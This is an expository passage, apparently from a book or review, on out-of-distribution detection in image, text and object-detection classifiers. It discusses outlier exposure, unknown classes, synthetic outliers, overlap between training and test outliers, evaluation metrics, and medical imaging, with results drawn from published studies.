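In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) asked how many outliers a network needs when it has only one known class. For example, a network trained to separate aeroplanes from random pictures had to reject the dataset's other classes, which they had removed from the outliers. On 30 ImageNet classes, taken one at a time, an ordinary two-way classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.977 with the full outlier set. About 256 random outliers were enough to beat the best earlier method, which scored 0.916. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on automobiles with only beavers as outliers was competitive at detecting images that were not automobiles.

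Hypersphere classification, which pulls the features of known examples towards a single point, reached an AUROC of up to 0.793 with just one outlier picture. That picture worked about as well as 32 random ones, but it came from an evolutionary search that maximised AUROC on the test data, so nobody could have chosen it in advance. With the worst picture from a similar search, the two-way classifier's AUROC dropped to 0.263, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The worst pictures often had colours similar to those of the known class, which suggests that near outliers are a poor choice when there are very few of them.

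A handful of outliers probably suffices here because a single class is narrow. Almost any other object differs from an aeroplane in many ways, and the network needs to pick up only some of them. The networks needed more outliers when Liznerski and colleagues treated one class as novel and all the others as known. The variety of the outliers also mattered in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, where the networks had ten or more known classes.

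Random pictures also fail when the novelty is subtle. In MVTec-AD, a dataset of factory photographs, the known class might be intact screws and the novel inputs damaged ones. Pictures of cats and lorries contain no information about scratches on a screw, and adding more random photographs barely changed the results. The full outlier set gave an AUROC of about 0.70, while the best specialised method scored about 0.99.

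Liznerski and colleagues also tried using no training examples, known or unknown. They used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, which measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. For each picture, they compared the match with "a photo of a ship" and the match with "a photo of something". The second caption is a catch-all hypothesis in words, and CLIP supplies the likelihood that Barnard said was missing. The average AUROC was 0.985 on CIFAR-10 and 0.971 on bird species, but only 0.590 on handwritten digits. The method doesn't require collecting outliers, but CLIP was probably trained on pictures of many of the "novel" classes. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern, though they also cite a test by CLIP's developers in which removing overlapping pictures hardly changed its performance on average.

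### Generated pictures

Collecting near outliers is laborious, so many researchers have tried to generate them. The early attempts used generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network makes pictures and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues trained a GAN to make pictures near a classifier's decision boundary, and trained the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on them. Hendrycks and colleagues reran this method without tuning it to each test set. For CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.881 without outliers, 0.896 with the GAN's pictures and 0.972 after further training on real outliers.

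GANs are also useful for testing. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained one to make examples of near novelty. They rewarded the GAN for pictures that several separately trained classifiers disagreed about, to keep its pictures outside the known classes. Detectors with nearly perfect scores on standard tests did consistently worse on these pictures. Disagreement is an imperfect sign of a new class, because classifiers can also disagree about a distorted picture of a known one.

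Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, usually guided by text. The methods differ in how they steer the model away from the known classes. Dream-OOD, as described in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), shifts the numbers that represent a class's text description and generates a picture from the result. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the known examples whose features lie closest to a decision boundary, pushes those features across it and turns them back into pictures. *GOOD* (2025) uses a classifier to guide the diffusion model towards regions where known examples are sparse. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) aims to generate pictures that look like a known class but show something else. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic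 Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses generated objects to train an unknown class for street scenes.

The boundary of "cat" is partly a boundary with "dog", so pushing a cat's features far enough across it may produce a picture of a dog rather than something novel.

Liao and colleagues report gains over earlier methods on standard benchmarks, as do the papers on GOOD and near-boundary synthesis. Those benchmarks contain real photographs, so the tests go beyond the methods' own synthetic outliers. But a diffusion model has learned from an enormous number of pictures, which probably include many of the test classes, so its outliers may cover those classes better than they would cover classes absent from its training data. *GOOD* notes that the diffusion model's training may limit how varied the outliers can be.

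### Outliers made from features

Generating artificial features inside the network takes less compute than generating images. VOS, a 2022 method, estimates how each known class's features are distributed and samples from the regions where that class is unlikely. The network learns to reject these samples, which surround the known classes as the network currently represents them. This training does not teach the network to reject a novel object whose features fall in the middle of a known class.

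*Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (Zhou, Ye and Zhan, 2021) introduced PROSER, which blends known examples instead. PROSER takes two examples from different classes, runs both through the first part of the network and averages their features with a random weight. It then runs the blend through the remaining layers and trains the network to classify it as "unknown". Zhou and colleagues avoid blending the original pictures because a mixture of two classes might look like a third.

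PROSER also uses the known examples to train the unknown output, which it calls a placeholder. It trains the placeholder to score second on each known example, behind only the correct class, so that the placeholder acts as a threshold that adjusts to the input. A network can have several placeholders, and only the highest-scoring one counts. This partly answers Dhamija and colleagues' objection that a single unknown class forces all outliers into one region. In tests with 15 known CIFAR-100 classes and up to 85 unseen ones, blending and placeholders each helped on their own, combining them worked best, and several placeholders worked better than one.

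PROSER had an AUROC of 0.891 on CIFAR-10 with six known classes and four unseen ones, compared with 0.677 for ordinary softmax and 0.699 for the better of two methods that trained on GAN images. The gap is misleading because Zhou and colleagues took the lower figures from earlier papers. On a comparable CIFAR-10 test, Wang, Vaze and Han later got 0.918 from a well-trained network that used ordinary softmax and was trained without outliers.

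Blends can cover only the space between known classes. If two known classes were centred on 0 and 6 in the one-dimensional example, their blends would lie almost entirely between those points, and training would contain nothing near −8. Whether this matters in practice depends on where a network puts the features of real novel inputs, so it needs testing on such inputs.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, ran such a test. Their method uses an effect called neural collapse. After long training, the features of each class bunch tightly around their average, and the class averages end up at equal distances from the overall centre and evenly spread around it. If that distance is m, a blend with weights w and 1 − w lies at a distance of

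m × √(1 − 2w(1 − w) × K/(K − 1)),

where K is the number of known classes. With ten classes, a half-and-half blend is only two-thirds as far from the centre as a typical known example. BootOOD trains the network to keep blends at these shorter distances, on the assumption that real novel inputs will then end up there too.

The test outliers were all real images. For a CIFAR-10 network, the near-novelty images came from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-novelty images showed digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The AUROCs were as follows.

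| Method | Training outliers | Near novelty | Far novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | None | 0.877 | 0.910 |
| VOS | Sampled features | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| BootOOD | Blended features | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Outlier exposure | Real pictures | 0.941 | 0.957 |

BootOOD's blends therefore helped with novel inputs that did not resemble them, while VOS did no better than using no outliers. Part of BootOOD's advantage comes from the choice of score. The near figure is 0.924 with feature length but 0.892 with the top softmax probability, which is only slightly better than an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, feature length gives 0.431, which is worse than guessing, so the paper uses a different score there and reaches 0.831. The results support training on blends, but they don't identify one score that works everywhere.

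### Unlabelled data from deployment

A system in use receives a stream of real inputs, most of them familiar and some novel. WOODS, a 2022 method by Julian Katz-Samuels and colleagues, uses this stream as its source of outliers, even though nobody has labelled it. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) uses the same model of the data, in which a share π of the stream is novel and the rest is known:

p(x|stream) = π × p(x|novel) + (1 − π) × p(x|known).

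Dividing by p(x|known) shows why the known inputs in the stream need not ruin the training:

p(x|stream)/p(x|known) = π × [p(x|novel)/p(x|known)] + (1 − π).

The left side is what a network estimates when it learns to separate the stream from a labelled set of known examples. It always rises with the ratio in square brackets, so an ideal network ranks inputs exactly as it would with clean outliers, but the differences between inputs are smaller. If 10% of the stream is novel, an input a hundred times more typical of the novel group than of the known one gets a ratio of 10.9 instead of 100, and an input that could only come from the known group gets 0.9 instead of 0. Real networks have to learn these smaller differences from limited data.

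Applying outlier exposure directly to such a stream would also train the network to be unsure about many known inputs, since nine in ten of the supposed outliers are known. WOODS instead limits how many labelled known inputs the network may reject, and trains it to reject as much of the stream as possible within that limit.

The stream is useful because it contains the novel inputs that a particular system actually receives, in the same style as the known ones. But it can't contain inputs that haven't arrived yet, and a type of input that appears once in a million examples will have almost no effect on training.

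### Overlap between training and test outliers

Outlier tests are usually meant to estimate how a network will handle novel inputs. If the test contains the same kinds of outlier as the training set, it partly measures how well the network learned those kinds. AUROC averages over the test outliers, so the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a detector scores 0.99 on kinds of outlier it has trained on and 0.75 on new ones. If 40% of the test outliers are of the familiar kinds, the reported AUROC is 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.75, or about 0.85.

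Hendrycks and colleagues guarded against this by removing every CIFAR picture from Tiny Images and every picture in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet from their larger set. But different pictures can still show similar things. Wang, Vaze and Han compared how strongly their networks responded to training outliers and to test outliers. For CIFAR-10, responses to 300K Random Images were very similar to responses to the test outliers. On the larger ImageNet tests, responses to Places and YFCC15M were less similar to those for the test outliers. They conclude that overlap largely explains why outlier exposure does so well on small benchmarks. This evidence is only suggestive, because the larger tests also have many more known classes and finer distinctions between them.

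A similar question applies to BootOOD's comparison, where outlier exposure leads on near novelty. The benchmark BootOOD follows normally uses TIN-597 for outlier exposure, and one of the benchmark's two near test sets is Tiny ImageNet. The classes differ, but both sets consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, which may explain some of the lead.

*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the training outliers must be far when the test outliers are near, and vice versa. This makes the test harder than many real situations, but it means a good result can't come from having seen the same kind of outlier in training.

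Overlap between the test outliers and the known classes has the opposite effect. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a near-novelty benchmark in which one of the supposedly novel classes was among the detector's training classes. Accepting examples from that class was correct, but an earlier audit had counted them as failures to detect near novelty.

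## How unknown classes perform on classes never shown in training

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a small experiment in which a network learned two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an unknown class trained on cups and skyscrapers. The network was then tested on the other 96 classes. The unknown class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

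The researchers judged resemblance by using BERT, a language model, to compare class names rather than images. This is a rough measure. For example, the mice in CIFAR-100 are animals, but the word "mouse" is also associated with "keyboard". The researchers also used only two outlier classes, far fewer than most developers would. There is little reason to expect a network trained with only cups and skyscrapers as outliers to group a hamster with them.

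Training on a wider set of outliers helps, but the pattern persists. In 2018, Dhamija and colleagues trained a digit classifier with Latin letters as its unknown class. The network grouped most Devanagari characters with the letters, but many others still overlapped with the digits, and it gave some of these a high probability of being a digit. Later experiments used up to nine million outliers and measured the effect more precisely.

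### Three tests on ImageNet

In 2024, Bisgin and colleagues ran three tests, each with known classes, outlier classes that appeared in both training and testing (with different pictures in each), and novel classes that appeared only in testing.

| Test | Known classes | Outlier classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | All dogs | Other four-legged animals | Devices, vehicles, food and the like |
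| Hunting dogs | Some hunting dogs | Other hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals |
| Mixed | Classes from several categories | More from the same categories | More from the same categories |

They trained the same network design in three ways: on the known classes alone, with an extra class for the outliers, and with a uniform target for the outliers. They scored every network by its highest known-class probability, so the extra class affected the score only by taking probability away from the known classes. The AUROCs were as follows.

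| Test | Training | Outlier classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Known classes only | 0.781 | 0.881 |
| | Extra class | 0.957 | 0.888 |
| | Uniform target | 0.993 | 0.966 |
| Hunting dogs | Known classes only | 0.702 | 0.773 |
| | Extra class | 0.865 | 0.762 |
| | Uniform target | 0.918 | 0.818 |
| Mixed | Known classes only | 0.736 | 0.801 |
| | Extra class | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| | Uniform target | 0.912 | 0.834 |

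The two columns differ in difficulty, so each method should be compared with the plain network in the same column. In the hunting-dog test, the plain network rejects the novel animals more reliably than the outlier breeds, because a cat or a horse looks less like a hunting dog than another hunting dog does. The uniform target's drop from 0.918 on breeds from training to 0.818 on the novel animals therefore understates how much of its benefit is lost. Its lead over the plain network falls from 0.216 to 0.045.

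The extra class does worse than the uniform target on novel classes. It gains 0.16 on the outlier breeds but loses 0.01 on the novel animals, and in the other two tests it gains less than 0.01 on novel classes. On novel classes, the uniform target keeps about 40% of its gain in the dog test, where those classes are things like vehicles and food, and about 20% in the other two.

Some of the uniform target's advantage over the extra class may come from giving the outliers more weight. Bisgin and colleagues weighted the extra class so that all the outliers together counted as much as one known class, whereas under the uniform target each outlier counted as much as each known picture.

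Scoring the plain network by its largest logit instead of its top probability did about as well on the novel classes as training with the uniform target, and it needed no outliers. The plain network's AUROC on novel classes was then 0.969 in the dog test, 0.852 for hunting dogs and 0.836 in the mixed test, all slightly or clearly higher than the uniform target's figures in the table. Scoring the uniform-target network by its largest logit as well gave 0.979, 0.829 and 0.834. With that score, training on outliers helped a little when the novel classes were far away and did nothing, or some harm, when they were closer. It still helped a lot on the outlier classes themselves, for example raising the hunting-dog figure from 0.732 to 0.924.

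Bisgin and colleagues recommend training on outliers when developers know which irrelevant inputs to expect. They conclude that none of the methods they tested improves much on a threshold on the ordinary softmax probability when the novel classes resemble the known ones.

### The open-set classification rate

Bisgin and colleagues included AUROC mainly to show that it can mislead. It ignores whether the classifier classifies known inputs correctly, and it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would accept half the outliers.

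They prefer the open-set classification rate, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced in 2018. It consists of two quantities, both of which depend on a threshold θ:

- Correct classification rate = the share of known inputs whose correct class ranks first with a score of at least θ.
- False positive rate = the share of outliers for which some known class scores at least θ.

Plotting the first rate against the second as θ varies gives a curve. At the end where the network accepts every input, the correct classification rate equals the network's ordinary accuracy.

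The earlier example of 20 familiar inputs and 5 outliers had an AUROC of 0.94. A threshold of 0.90 accepts 18 of the familiar inputs and one outlier, so the false positive rate is 20%. The correct classification rate is 90% if the classifier classifies all 18 correctly, and 60% if it classifies only 12 correctly. The AUROC is 0.94 in both cases because it depends only on the scores.

The choice of measure changes how methods rank. In the dog test, the best AUROC on novel classes was 0.979, from the uniform-target network scored by its largest logit. Applying OpenMax, the 2016 method based on distances between features, to the same network gave 0.954. But at a threshold that accepts one novel picture in a thousand, OpenMax correctly classified 36% of the dogs, compared with 21% for the largest logit. At one in a hundred the figures were 59% and 50%, and at one in ten the two methods did equally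 well. OpenMax is therefore the better choice for a developer who can tolerate very few false positives, despite its lower AUROC.

This measure also shows how many correct answers on known classes are lost by rejecting novel inputs. In the hunting-dog test, the uniform-target network classifies 66% of the known dogs correctly if it accepts every input. When the threshold is strict enough to reject 99% of the novel animals, it accepts and correctly classifies only 23% of the known dogs, compared with 19% for the plain network and 15% for the network with an extra class.

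The open-set classification rate combines classifying known inputs with rejecting unknown ones, so a network that gets better at telling dog breeds apart can improve its curve without getting better at rejecting a cat. AUROC is still useful when the only question is whether a score separates known inputs from outliers. Neither measure reduces well to a single number for choosing a system. Some networks give so many inputs a probability of 1 that no threshold reaches a very low false positive rate. Their curves stop short, so the areas under them can't be compared.

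### Nine million outliers for CIFAR-10

Bitterwolf and colleagues published a similar comparison in 2022 with far more varied outliers. Their known classes were the ten in CIFAR-10, and their training outliers were about nine million photographs from OpenImages, shrunk to the same size. They trained the networks in closely matched ways and measured FPR95, here the percentage of outliers accepted. The table gives results for two scores for the extra class, the unknown output (s1) and the highest probability among the known classes (s2).

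| Test pictures | Plain classifier | Extra class, s1 | Extra class, s2 | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures from OpenImages | 63.7 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| House numbers | 47.9 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Celebrity faces | 76.0 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Classrooms | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 72.0 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

The unknown output works well in the first four rows. With it, the classifier accepts one in forty house numbers as animals or vehicles, compared with about half for a plain classifier. Faces and classrooms may not be very novel, since a collection of nine million everyday photographs surely contains both, but a developer would still be glad of the result.

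On CIFAR-100, whose classes are different from CIFAR-10's but often similar, the unknown output is worse than having no unknown class. It accepts 72% of these pictures, while the plain classifier accepts 60%. Outlier exposure and s2, which take the classifier's own uncertainty into account, do slightly better than the plain classifier, accepting about 55%. They do worse than the plain classifier when CIFAR-100 is the known data, accepting about 85% of CIFAR-10 pictures compared with its 81%. The unknown output accepts 94%.

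Using 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers instead of OpenImages produced an exception. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with an unknown output then accepted only 25% of CIFAR-100 pictures, compared with 63% for a plain classifier. Both CIFAR datasets also came from Tiny Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures from the outliers, but the remaining pictures had the same small format and probably many of the same subjects. These outliers didn't help when the two datasets were swapped. A network trained on CIFAR-100 accepted about 82% of CIFAR-10 pictures with or without the unknown output.

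When house numbers were the only training outliers, the unknown output rejected every new house number in the test, but it accepted 55% of CIFAR-100 pictures and 100% of random-noise images. A plain classifier accepted 63% and 76%, so training on house numbers helped a little with CIFAR-100 but not with noise.

### Evidence that outlier training transfers

The best evidence for training on outliers still comes from Hendrycks and colleagues in 2018. They tested outlier exposure on five image classifiers and three text classifiers, using many kinds of outlier absent from training, and did not tune the method to any of the test sets. Average AUROC rose for all eight classifiers. It rose from 0.649 to 0.922 for a network trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and from 0.665 to 0.906 for one trained on 365 kinds of scene.

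The text results were just as good. The training outliers were sentences from Wikipedia, while the test outliers included picture captions, restaurant reviews and emails. A network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic improved from 0.827 to 0.977, and one that sorted questions by type improved from 0.821 to 0.993. Neither was trained on restaurant reviews or emails, so they had learned something more general than how to recognise Wikipedia sentences.

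These averages cover very different kinds of test. Results are more mixed for novel inputs from sources related to the known classes, with one far case included for comparison.

| Known classes | Novel inputs | AUROC without outliers | AUROC with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Scenes | 0.769 | 0.998 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 0.728 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.933 |
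| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
| 365 kinds of scene | 69 other kinds of scene | 0.615 | 0.631 |

The last two rows show almost no improvement. In the second row, the network caught nearly all the novel pictures, even though they came from the same collection as the known ones. Its training outliers came from the larger version of ImageNet, which still covered some 21,000 classes besides the standard 1,000. Many of those must be closely related to the 800 in the test. If so, the result is evidence that a network trained on a sufficiently dense set of outliers, where one is available, can detect novel classes close to the known ones.

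A test by Bitterwolf and colleagues on larger photographs supports this reading. The known classes were nine broad groups of ImageNet animals, and the training outliers were the rest of the standard ImageNet classes, which include many kinds of vehicle but hardly any flowers. The classifier with an unknown output accepted 0.01% of car pictures, 0.3% of aircraft pictures and 21% of flower pictures as known. A plain classifier accepted 73%, 50% and 60%.

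Studies disagree about whether an extra class or a uniform target works better. Hendrycks and colleagues found a reject class less competitive than outlier exposure, which uses a uniform target, and Bisgin and colleagues later found the same. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both in the same way, they performed almost equally. On average across five combinations of known classes and outliers, outlier exposure accepted 19.5% of test outliers, and the extra class accepted 19.3% with s1 and 19.6% with s2. The weighting of outliers and other training details probably account for much of the disagreement. The choice of outliers made a far larger difference than the choice of loss.

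### Distance to the known classes and to the outliers

Most of these results make sense if an input's fate depends on whether it lies closer to the known classes or to the training outliers. For two equally common groups with the same bell-curve spread of 1, the log-odds that an input is known are exactly

(d_out² − d_in²)/2,

where d_in is its distance from the centre of the known group and d_out its distance from the centre of the outliers. The one-dimensional example with centres at 0 and 6 was a case of this formula. With many groups on each side, the nearest ones matter most.

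The network rejects bottles because they are more like cups, which it was trained to reject, than keyboards, which are a known class, but it accepts hamsters because they are closer to porcupines, another known class. If a scene classifier was trained with pictures of objects as outliers, a new kind of scene will resemble the known scenes much more than any object, so the classifier is likely to accept it.

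The formula also suggests why CIFAR-10 is so hard for a network trained on CIFAR-100, while the reverse is easier. A hundred known classes cover a much wider range of images than ten. For example, CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, so a truck from CIFAR-10 has a close neighbour among the known classes, and adding outliers elsewhere doesn't change that.

The unknown output did worse than a plain classifier on CIFAR-100 after training with OpenImages. One likely reason is that the distance between pictures depends on how they were made as well as what they show. In a simplified two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis is content, the vertical axis is style, and the known pictures are centred on (0, 0). A novel object in the known style lies at (3, 0). The nearest outliers show similar objects in a different style, at (3, 5). The novel picture is 3 units from the centre of the known group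 and 5 from the outliers, so its log-odds are (25 − 9)/2 = 8, or about 3,000 to 1 in favour of "known". If those outliers had shared the known style, they would also have been at (3, 0), and the log-odds would have been −4.5, or about 90 to 1 in favour of "unknown".

CIFAR-100 shares its style with CIFAR-10 because both came from Tiny Images, so a network that learned to recognize outliers by their style could not use it to reject CIFAR-100 pictures. This would explain why outliers from Tiny Images worked so much better than nine million from OpenImages. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that even resizing the outliers by a different method would give a network such a shortcut. A plain classifier cannot learn this shortcut, since all its training pictures share one style. The explanation is a conjecture, because Tiny Images may also have worked better by containing more of the objects in CIFAR-100.

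Comparing distances is of little use for inputs that are far from both the known classes and the training outliers. Noise, for example, resembles no photograph, and outlier exposure raised the AUROC of Hendrycks and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet classifier only from 0.620 to 0.651 on one type of noise, in which every pixel value is at one of two extremes. The novel animals in the hunting-dog test may be a subtler case. The network had learned what distinguishes one breed from another, such as ear shape or coat pattern, and these details don't determine which side of the boundary a cat should fall on. "Far novelty is easy" is therefore only a rule of thumb, and it holds best when the outliers are varied enough that some of them are closer to the input than the known classes are.

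How well an unknown class performs on novel classes depends on distances between classes in the network's own features, which nobody can determine from a dictionary or by looking at the pictures. Word similarity and the WordNet hierarchy are useful substitutes, but a network may never have learned the features that separate a novel class from a known one.

### Costs for the known classes

Training on outliers can also make a network worse at classifying the known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared a CIFAR-10 network trained in the ordinary way with one trained with outlier exposure, which used the shrunken ImageNet photographs of TIN-597 as outliers. It tested both under covariate shift, where the pictures change but still show the ten known kinds of object. Two test sets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, contain pictures from other sources, and the third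 contains CIFAR-10 pictures altered with effects such as noise, blur, snow and fog. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% across these tests.

Accuracy here means that the correct class ranks first, with no option to decline. The network gave more wrong answers, which is worse than giving the same answers with less confidence. A network trained to flatten its probabilities on unfamiliar pictures may also flatten them on slightly unfamiliar pictures of known objects, and once the scores are nearly equal, small errors can change which class ranks first. The choice of outliers may have made this worse. STL-10 and part of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as does TIN-597, so the network may have learned to associate the look of ImageNet photographs with outliers. This shared source can't explain the errors on altered CIFAR-10 pictures.

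Other groups found no such drop in accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues reported an error rate of 5.16% for a plain CIFAR-10 network, 5.27% after brief outlier exposure, and 4.26% when they used outliers from the start of training. The CIFAR-10 networks of Bitterwolf and colleagues were about 95% accurate with or without OpenImages. The 2025 experiment found a drop on ordinary pictures too, so its set-up may be unfavourable. But the earlier figures do not measure accuracy under covariate shift, and a network whose score on the standard test set is unchanged may no longer recognise a cat in the snow.

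Some of the gains in outlier detection are examples of this same problem, because the network gets better at flagging inputs that it should be able to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier to label film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, then tested it on reviews from a different website, IMDB, which they counted as outliers. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC on that set from 0.543 to 0.859, which is a large improvement by the test's measure. However, the two labels still apply to IMDB reviews, as they did to the product reviews in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test.

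### Large pretrained networks

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards, and most learned only from the known classes and the outliers. A network pretrained on a huge, varied set of images may already represent hamsters and porcupines quite differently, in which case adding an unknown class would help less.

The 2025 study compared many such networks, none of which had an unknown class. The known classes were the standard 1,000 in ImageNet, and the near-novelty test used pictures of other classes from the larger ImageNet collection. ResNet-50, a common design trained only on the known classes, accepted 77% of the novel pictures at the FPR95 threshold when scored by its top probability. Pretraining clearly helps, but the largest network in the comparison, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on an internet-scale collection, still accepted 56%, or 45% when scored by its largest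 logit.

In a wider survey of 54 networks, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found a sudden jump in AUROC among those pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, although their accuracy on the known classes was hardly different from that of similar networks. The "novel" classes in the test came from that same collection. Developers had then retrained these networks to name only the 1,000 known classes, but the features learned for the other classes evidently remained useful.

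Pretraining can thus serve much the same purpose as a very large set of training outliers, and it raises the same question of whether a test class is really new. The paper recommends extensive pretraining on many classes for detecting outliers with a classifier. It describes an extra "anything else" class as the most natural fix for a classifier that has no such option, but only where developers can collect examples representative of what the system will meet. It calls that assumption unrealistic for a self-driving car, which meets different surprises each time.

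## Unknown classes in object detection, medical imaging and dialogue systems

An unknown class is optional for many image classifiers, but some systems need one, or something like it, in everyday use. An object detector has to ignore most of every picture. A medical classifier is given cases of diseases that are each rare but common as a group, and a bank's chatbot receives requests unrelated to banking.

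### Background regions in object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each known object in a picture and names it. It examines many candidate regions, most of which show only road, sky or wall. Faster R-CNN, a widely used design, has a background class for these regions.

The training labels come from boxes that people drew around the known objects. A program compares each candidate region with these boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 100 × 100 boxes, one shifted sideways by half its width, share 5,000 of 15,000 pixels, so their IoU is 1/3. A region that has a high IoU with a labelled horse becomes an example of "horse", and a region whose IoU with every labelled object is too low becomes an example of "background".

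Object detection datasets label only some of the objects in their pictures. PASCAL VOC, a standard dataset, has labels for 20 classes, and the larger COCO has 80. If an elephant stands beside a horse and "elephant" is not a labeled class, the regions around the elephant also become background examples. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) points out that detectors therefore learn to treat many real objects as background. This is useful if the detector only has to report known objects, because the elephant serves as a training outlier that nobody had to collect separately. It doesn't help with kinds of object that appear in no training picture.

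*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) formally tested background classes on unseen objects, which had not been done in 2018. The test pictures included elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, none of which are VOC classes. Faster R-CNN detected a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93. Its outputs for a region sum to 1, so the "background" score for the supposed cow was at most 0.04. RetinaNet, which makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class and has no background output, detected a cow with a score of 0.77.

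Dhamija and colleagues measured the overall effect of unknown objects with wilderness impact, which is based on how far a detector's precision (the share of its detections that are correct) falls when such objects are added to the test. Faster R-CNN was less affected than RetinaNet and YOLO. But they conclude that it is unrealistic to expect a detector to reject objects that were never sampled in training.

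Evaluation of Faster R-CNN uses each known class's probability on its own, without checking whether "background" scored higher, because it often does even for known objects. The background class therefore affects the results only by lowering the known classes' probabilities, as in the s2 score.

### Separating unknown objects from background

A self-driving car that ignores an unfamiliar object, such as an elephant, is not much safer than one that misclassifies it. Open-world detection, which Joseph and colleagues introduced, requires a detector to draw a box around an unfamiliar object and label it "unknown". People can then name the new objects, and the detector learns them as additional classes.

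Training needs examples of "unknown" objects, which nobody has labelled. Joseph and colleagues' detector, ORE, creates them using the part of Faster R-CNN that estimates whether a region contains any object. ORE takes the highest-scoring regions that don't overlap a labelled object and relabels them from "background" to "unknown". Some of these regions will contain real objects, such as an elephant, but others will contain only background, such as an eye-catching shadow. *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026) also uses automatic labels, but filters out noisy ones and adjusts their number to the number of known classes.

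Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, examined how several versions of a detector trained to recognize 20 classes handled 15,704 unknown objects. The detector placed a reasonably accurate box on 67.3% of the objects and missed the rest. Without an unknown output, it gave every boxed object a known label, for example labeling trucks as cars 66% of the time.

The next version had one extra output, "not known", for both background and unknown objects. This cut the share of objects that received only known labels to 0.4%, but the detector now found only 0.52% of the unknown objects. It could report at most 100 boxes per picture, and it chose those with the highest scores. The median probability of "not known" was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects, probably because an unfamiliar object often resembles a known one, as a zebra resembles a horse. Background patches therefore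 filled the list, and this step removed 61.1% of the unknown objects.

Ranking boxes with a *lower* "not known" probability first raised the share of objects found to 37.6%. The final version ranks boxes by how well they seem to fit an object of any kind, an estimate it learns from known objects alone. It finds 43.5%, against 24.6% for the best earlier detector on the same test, and its accuracy on known classes stays within a point of the version without an unknown output. A single catch-all output was enough to prevent most of the wrong labels, but finding the objects required a separate estimate of whether a region contained an object.

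Part of the gain comes from labelling more of the 100 boxes "unknown", and recall doesn't count false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues limited their detector to as many unknown boxes as each rival produced, it still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects. A harder problem for judging novelty is that the training pictures may contain unlabelled objects from the "unknown" classes. The detector learns to call those objects "not known", so a truck in the test may be a kind of outlier it already saw in training. The 0.4% figure may be much worse for objects absent from every training picture.

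On aerial and satellite photographs, the detector in *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) raised the share of unknown objects found from 2.8% to 19.9%, but still missed about four in five. It also reduced the number of unknown objects mistaken for known ones from 1,833 to 1,143.

It is unclear what such a detector should find. A car is an object, but its wheels, number plate and window sticker are arguably objects too. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) argues that a detector needs a definition of what to find, which conflicts with requiring it to find anything unknown. One solution is to restrict the task to unseen members of a broad category, such as unfamiliar animals. NEST instead assigns each unknown object to a broader category after finding it. With 60 known classes and 20 unknown ones, it assigned the right category to 49.5% of the unknown objects it found, or 27% of all the unknown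 objects in the test.

### Rare skin conditions

Medical imaging tests near novelty more directly, because an unfamiliar disease can look very much like a familiar one. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs from ordinary digital cameras. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases were the known classes, and the other 199, some with a single case, were outliers.

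Training used 1,111 cases of 68 rare conditions as outliers, model selection used 66 other conditions, and the final test used 937 cases of a further 65. No patient or outlier condition appeared in more than one group.

Instead of one unknown class, their method has a separate output for each of the 68 training conditions. The unknown score is the sum of these outputs. Suppose a novel rash gets 0.35 for eczema and 0.05 for each of thirteen rare conditions. Eczema is the most likely single diagnosis, but the rare conditions add up to 0.65, so the system can decline to answer. The loss for an outlier is

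−log p(its own condition) − λ × log p(any training outlier condition).

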